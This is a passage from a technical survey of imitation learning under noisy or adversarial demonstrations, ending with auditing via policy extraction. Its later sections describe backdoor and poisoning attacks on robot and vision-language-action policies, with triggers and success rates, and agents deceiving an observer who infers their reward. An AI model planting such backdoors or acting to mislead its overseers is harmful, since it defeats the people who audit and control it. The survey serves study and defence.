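
| Errors in the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
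|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random slips among four moves, ε = 0.4 | 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| One repeated error, ε = 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| One repeated error, ε = 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 12% |

The method therefore assumes that the right action is already the most common one. If it isn't, reweighting makes the clone worse.

Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, using five rounds and averaging the predictions of five networks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator without slips, a single ordinary clone scored 0.20 on average and a group of five ordinary clones scored 0.44. The reweighted group averaged 0.75, scoring close to 1 on two robots but only 0.57 and 0.36 on the other two. As expected from the table, the method was less effective when every error was the same action (applying no force). Training also takes 25 times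 as much computation as it does for a single clone.

### Confidence scores

If a person can say which steps are good, the right action no longer has to be the most common. The ideal weight for a recorded action is the probability that it came from the right policy:

*w*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − ε) × π\*(*a* | *s*) / π_D(*a* | *s*).

Multiplying the mixture by this weight leaves (1 − ε) × π\*, which is the right policy up to a constant. In the last row of the table above, the repeated error would get a weight of 0, and the clone would learn the right action from the remaining 40% of the data.

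The methods 2IWIL and IC-GAIL use confidence scores to guide an adversarial learner like GAIL, which also has to practise in the environment. Sasaki and Yamashina compared them with reweighting on three of the simulated robots. They pooled 20 datasets in which the share of random actions ranged from 5% to 100%, so on average more than half of the actions were random. GAIL learned almost nothing, while 2IWIL scored between 1.02 and 1.22 and IC-GAIL between 0.63 and 1.23. Reweighting scored between 1.00 and 1.09 without confidence scores or practice. This was possible because the random actions were scattered and the right action was still the most common.

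The drawback is that somebody has to provide the scores, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, point out are usually hard to get. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, show that a learner can tolerate bad demonstrations without scores if its classifier uses a symmetric loss, for which the penalties for calling an example "expert" and "not expert" always add up to the same amount.

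Another common approach is to use a small set of expert demonstrations to decide which parts of a larger, mixed set to trust. Yang and colleagues found that this can do worse than training on the expert set alone. When a simulated arm had to put a lid on a box, three such methods succeeded 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 55% for a clone trained only on the expert set. On the task with two blocks, the same methods scored 4% to 28%, compared with 34% for the clone. Yang and colleagues suggest that resemblance to an expert is a poor guide when there are several good ways to do the task.

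### Surpassing the demonstrator

Reweighting and confidence scores can remove a demonstrator's occasional mistakes, but they can't produce a skill that nobody demonstrated. Most methods for inferring a reward have the same limit, because they choose a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, receives demonstrations ranked from worst to best, without the actions. It trains a network that gives each state a reward, and models the probability that trajectory *j* ranks above trajectory *i* as

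exp(*R_j*) / (exp(*R_i*) + exp(*R_j*)),

where *R* is the total reward of a trajectory. Suppose three demonstrations of a walking robot cover 2, 4 and 6 metres, and the ranking follows the distance. A reward of 1 per metre makes the third demonstration preferable to the second with probability 88%. A reward of zero everywhere gives only 50%, so the ranking counts against it. Reinforcement learning can then look for a gait that covers 20 metres.

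In the walking and running tests, the demonstrations came from a program at different stages of its training. Brown and colleagues kept only its worse runs, in some cases as few as nine, and ranked them by the true reward. To get enough training data from so few runs, they compared 5,000 random pairs of 50-step excerpts and assumed that the excerpt from the better run was better. This assumption is sometimes false, but it holds often enough to be useful. On these tasks and a set of Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. T-REX also tolerated errors in the ranking, and could learn from a novice's attempts by treating later ones as better.

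Poor demonstrations help here because they show the network what to avoid. But the method assumes that whatever makes mediocre demonstrations better than bad ones would also improve on the best ones. If an instructor ranks learner drivers travelling at 30 to 50 kilometres an hour, and ranks the faster ones higher, the inferred reward may favour driving at 150 kilometres an hour.

T-REX did much worse in Sasaki and Yamashina's comparison, where it scored 0.59, 0.00 and 0.44 on the three robots. The ranking in that test reflected how often the demonstrator acted at random, and the best demonstrations were already close to perfect, so extrapolation could add little. Sasaki and Yamashina were also promoting a rival method.

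Two recent alternatives do not need a ranking. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume that people aim for an acceptable result rather than the best possible one. Their learner is given a list of costs and tries to beat each demonstration by a margin on all of them. For landing a spacecraft, the costs might be the distance from the pad and the speed of rotation. A landing that is at least as good as the demonstrator's on every cost must be acceptable to the demonstrator, however they weight the costs. The list is the extra information this method needs, and it has to include everything the demonstrator cares about.

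In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine imitation with a reward for exploring. They report better-than-expert scores on Atari games and simulated robots with fewer demonstrations than earlier work, but acknowledge that such rewards can lead an agent to pursue something the demonstrations never implied. Rewarding exploration works well in many video games, where reaching new places usually means progress, but it may work poorly for kitchen tasks.

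### Changing the recorded actions

The methods above determine which recorded actions to trust, without changing them. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) introduces a method that lets the learner change them. It assumes that the action the person intended lies within some distance Δ of the one they showed.

Suppose a person steers by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 in three nearly identical states. An ordinary clone may try to fit all three values. With Δ = 0.25, the first action could have been anything from 0.05 to 0.55, the second from 0.45 to 0.95, and the third from 0.15 to 0.65. A constant angle of 0.5 fits all three ranges, so the learner can adopt this simpler explanation.

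The training loss is low when the policy confidently predicts some action within the allowed range, and high when the policy is uncertain or predicts an action outside it. The loss has no explicit term for simplicity, but neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states, so a network that can output any action within each range tends to learn a smooth policy. If Δ is zero, the method is ordinary cloning. If Δ is very large, any confident policy has a low loss, and the demonstrations no longer matter. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling the actions to a standard size, with larger values for less skilled teachers.

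The study used new demonstrations from 20 people and an existing dataset in which six operators of varying skill moved a can with a robot arm. Counterfactual cloning did better than three alternatives, by the margins shown in the table.

| Task | Ordinary clone | Clone that sees five recent states | Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crossing a junction | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Balancing a pole | 39% | 51% | 38% |
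| Driving from images | 2,370% | 276% | 563% |
| Moving a can | 21% | 15% | 11% |

The figure of 2,370% is probably so large mainly because the ordinary clone drove so badly. In another test, a real robot arm learned air hockey from the same 20 people, who sometimes missed the puck. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, the arm hit the puck significantly more often with counterfactual cloning than with any of the three other methods. Reweighting sometimes did better when simulated demonstrators usually chose the right action but made random mistakes, which is the case it was designed for.

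Counterfactual cloning also assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing. If they pass an obstacle on different sides, the policy will probably settle on one side, which is often harmless, but if they have different goals, it may learn one and ignore the rest. The method also doesn't protect against an error that everyone makes consistently, because a policy that includes the error is a simple explanation of the data.

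Chen and colleagues also change the data, but their method estimates which parts are corrupt before repairing them:

1. Judge the states and actions separately, and mark the more typical half of each as clean. An action is typical if many similar ones occur in the data.
2. Take the steps where both state and action look clean, and train one diffusion model to restore a state given its action and another to restore an action given its state.
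3. Where only one of the two looks corrupt, use the other to restore it, unless the estimated noise is too small to matter.
4. Discard the steps where both look corrupt, and clone a policy from the rest.

The repair works only if at least half the data is clean, the errors look unusual, and the state and action contain enough information about each other.

Restoration raised a clone's success rate at picking up an object from 44% to 91%, while reweighting with five networks reached only 53%. The gains were smaller for pushing an object (68% to 80%) and turning a block in a robot hand (46% to 52%). When every error had an offset of 0.4, restoration raised success from 9% to 76%, so it can correct some systematic errors that averaging cannot. With uniform noise centred on zero, it did no better than cloning (72% against 75%), because the corrupt values no longer stood out.

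The method is sensitive to how much of the data is marked as clean. Success was 91% when Chen and colleagues marked half the data as clean, but fell to 33% when they marked 40% and to 54% when they marked 90%. They also note that the method does not correct clumsy behaviour that the sensors recorded accurately.

### Language critiques

A confidence score can mark an action as bad but doesn't identify what was wrong with it. Yang and colleagues therefore attach a short text to each recorded step, describing how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict this text from the state and action. They then train a policy to copy expert demonstrations, with an extra penalty whenever the policy's action would make the expert's text less likely. The language model learns from both good and bad demonstrations,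 so the bad ones influence the policy even though it never copies them.

The critiques raised a clone's average success rate over eight simulated tasks from 72% to 79%, and a diffusion policy's from 79% to 83%. On the task of putting the lid on the box, the clone improved from 55% to 80%. The critiques also helped when Yang and colleagues had no clean expert set and had to pick out promising sequences automatically. When only a third of the selected steps came from a real expert, the clone's success rate on the lid task rose from 50% to 71%. But on a sweeping task where 84% of the selected steps were expert ones, the ordinary clone succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the clone trained with critiques.

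Most of the extra information comes from the engineers, who write rules by hand for each task. A program generates the texts by applying these rules to quantities such as the distance to the object and whether the gripper is closed. When Yang and colleagues used texts from OpenAI's o4-mini instead, the clone succeeded on the lid task only 55% of the time, no better than without critiques. Shuffling the rule-based texts between steps gave almost the same result. Replacing the sentences with category labels that carried the same information gave an average of 74% over the eight tasks. The wording may therefore contribute something, but someone first has to know what good behaviour looks like at each stage, and an engineer who knows that could often write a reward function.

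### Causal confusion

A clone can also fail when every demonstration is perfect, if the state contains a misleading cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from a camera inside the car. The images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well, the clone may learn to brake because the light is on. But when the clone is driving, the light comes on only if the clone is already braking. If the dashboard is covered, the clone has to look for pedestrians and drives better, even though it has less information.

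This can happen even when the training has no flaw. Suppose that in every 100 steps, the driver brakes for 10 in a row because a pedestrian is in the way. The light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. At each step, the clone has an independent 5% chance of misperceiving whether a pedestrian is in the way.

| What the clone sees | Chance that the driver brakes when the clone sees a pedestrian | Error rate on recorded drives |
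|---|---:|---:|
| Road only | 68% | 5% |
| Road and light, with the light off | 18% | 1.5% overall |

The driver starts braking on only one of the 90 steps when the light is off. On the other 89, the clone mistakenly detects a pedestrian an average of 4.45 times, so most of the pedestrians it detects while the light is off aren't there. A clone that takes the most probable action will therefore never start braking, and the light will never come on. It still makes fewer than a third as many errors on the recorded drives as the clone that sees only the road and brakes correctly.

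De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the state in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, they drew the action on the screen. The clones predicted the demonstrator's actions well on held-out data, but when acting on their own, they generally scored lower than clones that weren't given the previous action.

The previous action is a common misleading cue, because a policy that sees several recent frames can often work out what it just did. Engineers can't just remove the earlier frames, since they may also show how fast things are moving. In Sagheb and Losey's tests, a clone that saw five recent states did better than an ordinary one at driving from images but worse at balancing a pole.

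De Haan and colleagues propose using interventions to find out which parts of the state matter. They first train one network to act on many subsets of the state variables by hiding a random selection each time. They then search for the best subset, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the different versions of the policy disagree, or by letting the versions act and seeing which earn the most reward. Both methods recovered much of the lost performance, but the first needs an expert on call and the second needs a reward signal, neither of which ordinary cloning requires. If the input is an image, the method must also split it into separate factors first, and it can't hide the brake light alone if the light shares a factor with the pedestrian.

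DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the states a clone reaches, can also help. A clone that fails to brake will produce many examples of a pedestrian in the road with the light off, and the demonstrator will label all of them "brake".

### Do larger datasets cure it?

In the braking example, more recordings of the same kind would only confirm the 18% figure. But extra data could solve the problem if they improved the clone's vision. If its vision were right 99% of the time, the chance that the driver brakes when the clone sees a pedestrian with the light off would rise to 53%, so the clone would brake.

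The experiments are consistent with this. De Haan and colleagues found that clones given the misleading cue either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never caught up. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) trained clones on up to 100 hours of simulated driving and found that performance could level off or even fall as they added data. One cause was that a stopped car usually stays stopped at the next step, so the clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating and sometimes failed to set off again.

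More recent robot datasets are far larger, but they combine many smaller collections, each recorded in only a few settings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that policies trained on such data still rely on irrelevant features. They trace the problem to the lack of variety within each collection and the large differences between collections. For example, if one laboratory always records a task against the same background, the policy can use the background to decide what to do. Recording that task against several backgrounds would remove this cue, but adding another collection of the same type would not.

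## Demonstrations supplied or altered by an adversary

Accidental errors do not usually fall where they would do the most damage. An adversary can put a few errors exactly there, or add a misleading cue to correct demonstrations and exploit it later. How much harm they can do depends on what they control:

- *Whole demonstrations.* Anyone who contributes to a shared dataset can perform part of the task wrongly on purpose.
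- *The recorded observations.* Someone who can edit the dataset may alter the images but leave the actions alone, so that every label is still correct.
- *The inputs at the time of use.* Someone who can interfere with the camera, or place an object in front of it, may not need to touch the training data.

The first two are forms of poisoning. A backdoor is poisoning that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a mark in the image. Some adversaries also control the training itself, for example because they publish a finished model for others to download.

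### Why defences against noise fail

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) consider an adversary who picks a fixed share of the recorded steps, below one half, and replaces them with anything. Averaging offers little protection against this. Suppose the correct steering angle in some state is 0.2, slightly to the right, and the adversary changes 20% of the recorded angles to −1, which is hard left. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.04, so the clone steers left.

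Taking the most common action protects against scattered mistakes, but an adversary can concentrate errors in one place. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 steps in a dataset come from one junction. An adversary who changes 300 of them to the same wrong turn alters only 0.3% of the data but makes that turn the most common action at the junction. Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting then makes the problem worse, because it favours the action that is already most common. Methods that repair unusual-looking values have a similar weakness, since an adversary can choose values that look normal.

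### A backdoor in a racing game

In the most worrying attacks, none of the recorded actions is wrong. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested such an attack on a simulated racing car, using demonstrations from a program trained by reinforcement learning. The car had five actions: gas, brake, left, right and do nothing. The researchers added a nine-pixel red square to the corner of 5% of the images labelled "gas", or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and cloned a policy from the altered data.

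When the square appeared, this policy chose gas 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the square it drove normally, scoring 839 on average, compared with 841 for the clean policy. A patch of random-looking grey noise, which is harder to notice, gave 80% control at the same rate of poisoning and nearly complete control when 20% to 25% of the gas images contained it.

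This attack creates causal confusion on purpose, with the square in place of the brake light. But the square is absent from 95% of the gas images, so the policy must also learn to accelerate without it, which is why its ordinary driving does not suffer. The score fell sharply only when the attackers marked more than 70% to 80% of the gas images. It collapsed when they marked all of them, presumably because the policy then had no examples of accelerating without the square.

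The harm also depends on when the trigger appears. Accelerating on a straight road may make no difference, but accelerating into a sharp bend can take the car off the track, where the policy's errors compound. Kalra and colleagues let the attacker show the trigger on 100 steps, either at random or when the policy assigned almost all its probability to actions other than accelerating.

| Trigger | Score without triggers | Random moments | Chosen moments |
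|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

The attacker had to see the policy's action probabilities and alter its camera image while it drove to choose the moments. That is a lot of access, although a physical object in the scene might serve as a trigger without altering the image digitally.

Ordinary performance tests would not reveal the backdoor. A test drive gives a normal score because the trigger never appears. Held-out demonstrations do not help either, because clean ones contain no trigger, and in those from the poisoned dataset the trigger always accompanies a correct "gas" label, so a policy that relies on it gets those images right. A tester also cannot try every possible trigger, since there are about 148 billion ways to place a nine-pixel square of a single colour on an image of this size, and a trigger could have any other shape.

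### Large robot models

Vision–language–action models have the same weakness. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared published attacks on three of these models in a common set of simulated tasks, with 4% of the data poisoned for the backdoors. One of these backdoors made each model fail at least 98% of its tasks on average when the trigger appeared.

Making a robot carry out a chosen sequence of movements is harder, because the attacker has to keep control through every stage of the task. Li and colleagues designed a backdoor that does this, and it succeeded 58.4% of the time on average in simulation and 50% of the time on a physical arm.

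Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations to make a robot ignore its instruction whenever a trigger object is in the scene, and instead pick up the object and put it on a plate. On one model and set of tasks, the robot did this in 86.4% of triggered trials. Without the trigger, it completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, close to the published figure of 97.6% for the unpoisoned model. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method using the same amount of poisoned data. With the earlier methods, the robot nearly always moved towards the trigger object but often failed to lift it, release it or place it properly.

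The attack also worked on a physical robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Even when trained on clean data alone, it completed only 62.5% of its normal tasks, and with the poisoned data it completed 60%.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the model and control its fine-tuning, so these results do not show what someone could do just by contributing 1% of a public dataset. When they replaced their special training procedure with a single shared set of updates, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 68.8%, and normal performance fell to 89.2%. When they kept the procedure but used a trigger object that they had not adapted to the model, the attack succeeded only 20.4% of the time. The threat is therefore greatest for people who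 download a finished model from a source they can't check.

Simple clean-up measures did little to weaken the attack. After 5,000 further training steps on clean demonstrations, it still succeeded 73.4% of the time. Compressing the images reduced its success rate to 75.2%, and blurring them reduced it to 72.6%. All three measures also made the robot somewhat worse at its normal tasks, so part of the reduction probably came from this general decline in performance.

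### Perturbing the inputs at the time of use

A policy trained on clean demonstrations can also fail if someone slightly alters its camera images while it is running. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared five cloning algorithms on three simulated robot-arm tasks. For each policy, the researchers computed one fixed pattern and added it to every image, changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its range. The policies' average success rate fell by 65% on the easiest task, lifting a cube, and by about 98% on the other two. A diffusion policy's success rate at putting a square nut on a peg fell from 96% to 1%.

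Random noise of the same strength usually did much less damage, and left that diffusion policy's success rate at 96%. Testing a policy with random noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a chosen pattern. The attacker may not need access to the policy, because a pattern computed for one policy can also disrupt another. On a task that involved moving a can, a pattern computed for the diffusion policy reduced an ordinary clone's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. Transfer was much weaker when the task was only to lift a cube. It can also be weak between large robot models. In Li and colleagues' comparison, one method made the first model fail every task, but the other two models failed 55% and 25% of theirs.

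### Learning from partly corrupted data

Liu and colleagues replace the average loss used in cloning with a median of averages. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the recorded steps at random into small batches.
2. For a pair of candidate policies, calculate the difference between their average losses in each batch.
3. Take the median of these differences over all the batches.
4. Choose the policy that does best, on this measure, against its strongest rival.

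Let ε be the share of the *N* steps that the adversary has altered, and let each batch contain *b* steps, where *b* is at most 1/(3ε). The ε*N* altered steps can spoil at most ε*N* of the *N*/*b* batches, so the spoiled share is at most ε*b*, which is no more than one third. Since most batches are clean, the median always lies within the range of the clean values, however extreme the spoiled ones are.

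Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.1 on each of 27 clean steps and 100 on each of three altered ones. The average loss is about 10. If we divide the 30 steps into ten batches of three, the altered steps fall in at most three batches, so the median of the batch averages is still 0.1.

Liu and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the learned policy and the demonstrator's is at most of order

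log(|Π|/δ)/*N* + τ,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, 1 − δ is the confidence level and τ is the value of the objective at the end of training. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data. But τ includes a part proportional to ε, which more data does not remove. The proof also assumes that one of the candidates is the demonstrator's policy. In addition, the engineer must have some idea of ε to set the batch size, and the rule for doing so cannot be met if ε is above one third, because a batch must contain at least one step.

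The guarantee on the policy's reward is much weaker. The bound on the shortfall in reward is the square root of the expression above, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 10%, the part of the bound due to corruption is about 3,200 times an unspecified constant. But if the reward at each step is at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound does not rule out complete failure unless the constant is very small.

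The method did much better in practice than this calculation suggests. On four simulated walking and running robots, with up to 20% of the actions corrupted, it performed nearly as well as an ordinary clone trained on clean data. It also beat Sasaki and Yamashina's reweighting. An ordinary clone trained on the corrupted data did badly, even when the dataset was increased from 5,000 to 80,000 steps. However, Liu and colleagues chose the corrupted steps at random, although their theory allows the adversary to choose them, so the tests don't show what would happen if someone concentrated the errors at one junction.

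The theoretical guarantee is of little help there either, because it limits only the average error over the states the demonstrator visits. An adversary who controls 1% of the data could still determine what the policy does in a situation that makes up less than 1% of the data. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the states the demonstrator visits, the guarantee does not cover the backdoor at all, because the average excludes the policy's behaviour in triggered states.

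Other methods estimate which demonstrations are trustworthy. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) aims to exclude adversarial demonstrations automatically by weighting each demonstration based on the model's entropy. The method does not need a simulator.

Discarding a whole demonstration wastes usable data if the adversary altered only part of it. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) splits each demonstration into two or three parts and compares each part with a small set of trusted demonstrations, measuring how often the same states and actions occur and how far apart the two paths get. A classifier then accepts or rejects the part. The program still keeps a rejected part if it earned nearly as much reward as the trusted version, since it may show a new but valid way to do the task. The program trains a separate policy for each stage of the task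 and links the policies.

Dasgupta tested the method on a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Altering 30% of the demonstrations had almost no effect on an ordinary clone, which still scored about 270. When the adversary altered the last 60% of the actions in 60% of the demonstrations, the clone's score fell to −17, and the repair raised it to 270. When the adversary altered 90% of the actions in 90% of the demonstrations, starting near the end, the repair raised the score from −528 to 269.

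Much of this recovery seems to come from the trusted demonstrations. In 12 of the 27 cases with two-part demonstrations, the program rejected both parts, and the score after repair was 268.76 every time, as expected if the policy had learned from the trusted set alone. In the six cases where it kept one part and rejected the other, the score averaged 270. Keeping the good parts might matter more if there were too few trusted demonstrations to learn from.

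The method also requires the learner to know the reward and assumes that good demonstrations resemble one another. It would probably miss a backdoor like the one in the racing game, because the altered demonstrations follow normal paths, contain the right actions and earn a normal reward.

### Detecting a trigger while the robot is running

If nobody can inspect the training data, one can instead watch for signs that a trigger has taken effect. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the Fu group that developed AIRL) do this in *TrustVLA* without retraining the model. They found that two different backdoors left similar traces inside the model. Its uncertainty, which normally varies across the image, became almost uniform, and its later layers attended more to a small region around the trigger.

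Their defence first records the normal range of these internal signals during clean runs. If the signals later leave that range, it searches for a small region of the image that brings them back to normal when hidden. It then fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the robot's policy. If no such region exists, the system reports a problem.

One of the backdoors made the robot fail every time when no defence was used. The defence reduced this backdoor's success rate to an average of 7.0% across four sets of tasks and hardly changed normal performance. Image compression and added noise had no effect on the backdoor, and trying to find and remove the harmful changes in the model's weights had almost no effect.

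The defence is designed for triggers that cover a small part of the image, up to about 6% in these tests. Fu and colleagues do not promise recovery from a trigger that changes the colour of the whole scene, a trigger that is inseparable from an object the robot needs, or an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to avoid leaving the usual traces. The defence also needs access to the model's internal signals, which users of a commercial robot may not have.

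### Demonstrators who act to mislead

An agent that knows it is being watched can also mislead an observer who wants to infer its reward. Reward inference assumes that the agent acts more or less rationally to obtain its reward. If the agent instead acts to deceive the observer, the observer will infer the reward that the behaviour was designed to suggest, and more demonstrations of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in that inference.

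This deception can be cheap. Take again the agent that earns 6 for a detour around a red tile and 8 − *x* for the straight path across it, where *x* is its penalty for entering red. Suppose the true penalty is 2.1, so crossing earns 5.9. If the agent crosses on 99 trips out of 100, it still collects over 98% of the maximum reward. But an observer who uses the maximum-entropy model from before will calculate

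*x* = 2 + ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −2.6,

and conclude that the agent likes red. The model treats a consistent choice as a sign of a strong preference, so an agent can give a false impression at little cost whenever two options are almost equally good.

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that this works in a larger problem, a simulation of defending a computer network. They designed policies to make the observer infer any false reward, infer a particular false reward, or be unable to choose between the true reward and a false one. All three kinds of policy misled the observer while earning at least 98% of an honest policy's reward. Kim and colleagues also prove limits on how much reward a policy can lose by deceiving the observer.

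They modelled the observer with three methods of reward inference, including maximum entropy, all of which rely on the average features of the demonstrations, such as how often the agent visits each kind of state. The agent can steer the inference by changing how often it does each thing, which changes these averages. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies the same principle to a radar that hides its strategy from a hostile target by choosing slightly worse responses. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) also reports that deceptive demonstrations expose the limits of reward inference.

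The observer's best chance of exposing the pretence is to make the agent lose more reward by keeping it up. If someone opened a second two-move route that avoided red, the agent on the grid could earn 8 by taking it, so it would give up 2.1, about a quarter of that reward, each time it crossed red instead. An agent that cares only about its reward on the grid would then stop crossing, which would contradict the inferred liking for red. But an agent that gains enough elsewhere from being misunderstood may keep crossing.

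## Auditing an agent by copying or predicting its policy

An auditor examining an agent from outside may only need to know how it will act, and can then study its policy and ignore its reward. One method is policy extraction, in which the auditor trains a simple, readable model to copy a complex policy and then examines the copy. An auditor who cannot question the agent can instead try to predict its behaviour from records of its past actions.

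### How VIPER copies a network

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, copies a neural network into a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree compares one number in the state with a threshold, such as whether the ball is more than 12 units from the left edge, and each leaf gives an action. The path from the top of the tree to a leaf is therefore a short list of inequalities. The method works as follows:

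1. Let the network act, and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. Draw a new dataset from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights, and train a tree on it.
4. Let the tree act, ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, add the answers to the records and return to step 2.

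After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. Without the weights, this would be DAgger with a network as the demonstrator. The weight of a state *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action *a*.

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward still to come if the network takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. *V*(*s*) is the total if it follows its usual policy from *s* onward. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in *s*.

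In the same three-by-three grid, reaching the goal scores 10, each move scores −1 and entering red scores a further −5. From the centre tile, the best route scores 8, while moving down into red and then to the goal scores 3, so the weight is 5. In the top left corner, the worst action is to push against the edge and waste a move, so the weight is 1. If the agent visited both tiles equally often, the centre would appear five times as often in the tree's training data.

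When a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability as *Q*. A state where the network chooses one of two actions 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and a state where it chooses both equally often gets 0. This treats confidence as a sign of importance, which may be wrong if the network is confident about choices that hardly matter.

Plain DAgger counts every disagreement equally. In Pong, the paddle's exact movements matter little while the ball is flying away from it, but DAgger still adds nodes to reproduce the network's action in each of these states. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because VIPER concentrates on the states where mistakes matter most. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score in Atari Pong, where 21 is perfect.

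| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The network played from images of the screen, while the trees received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189, but the tree needed 9,757 nodes.

Counting disagreements can also favour the wrong copy. One of Bastani and colleagues' examples can be pictured as a corridor with a staircase just before its left end. The best prize is down the stairs, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at the stairs, but it walks past them and gets nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward. VIPER's weights would not fix this case, because they depend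 on the worst available action rather than the one the copy chose. In this corridor, trying to go down in the wrong place ends the episode, so every state between the two ends has the same weight.

The weights depend on how much of the network's reward a wrong action would lose, which also matters for a safety audit. If every action in a state earns about the same reward, that state gets a weight near zero, even if one of the actions would injure a bystander. The copy may then get that choice wrong.

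### Proving that a controller never loses

Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of how Atari Pong behaves, so they used a toy version to show what an auditor can prove about a decision tree. In the toy version, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. VIPER extracted a tree with only 31 nodes, which played perfectly in test games.

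The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so the round trip takes at most 40 steps. The researchers wrote the rules of the game, the tree and the claim that the ball always returns as one logical formula, then used the Z3 solver to search for a starting state that makes the claim false. If no such state exists, the claim holds for every possible starting position and speed, which test games alone could not prove.

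The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problem states fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

Their results for cart-pole, in which a cart must balance a pole, were weaker. A three-node tree achieved a perfect score, but the safety proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. They also tried to prove that a controller would bring the system to rest, but found that neither the tree nor the network would, although both had perfect scores. They had to train a new tree on a different controller.

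They also measured robustness, which is how far the state can change before the chosen action changes. For a decision tree that played Pong, the measurement took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a comparable neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### From the copy to the original

The proof applies only to the tree. In toy Pong, the solver found a flaw in the tree that the original network didn't have, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the network has other flaws. The proof therefore helps only if the tree replaces the network, or if the auditor can show that the two agree in the situations that matter.

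The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, which Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, define as how often the copy chooses the same action as the original. A good score on the task does not guarantee agreement. Their best VIPER copy for cart-pole earned the maximum reward with a fidelity of 97%, so it would disagree with the original network on about six steps in a game of 200. On a spacecraft-landing task, the network scored 191, while the best VIPER copy scored about 215 and one of Vasic and colleagues' own copies scored over 260. The higher scores are good for someone who wants to use the copy, but an auditor can infer from them that the copy behaves differently from the network.

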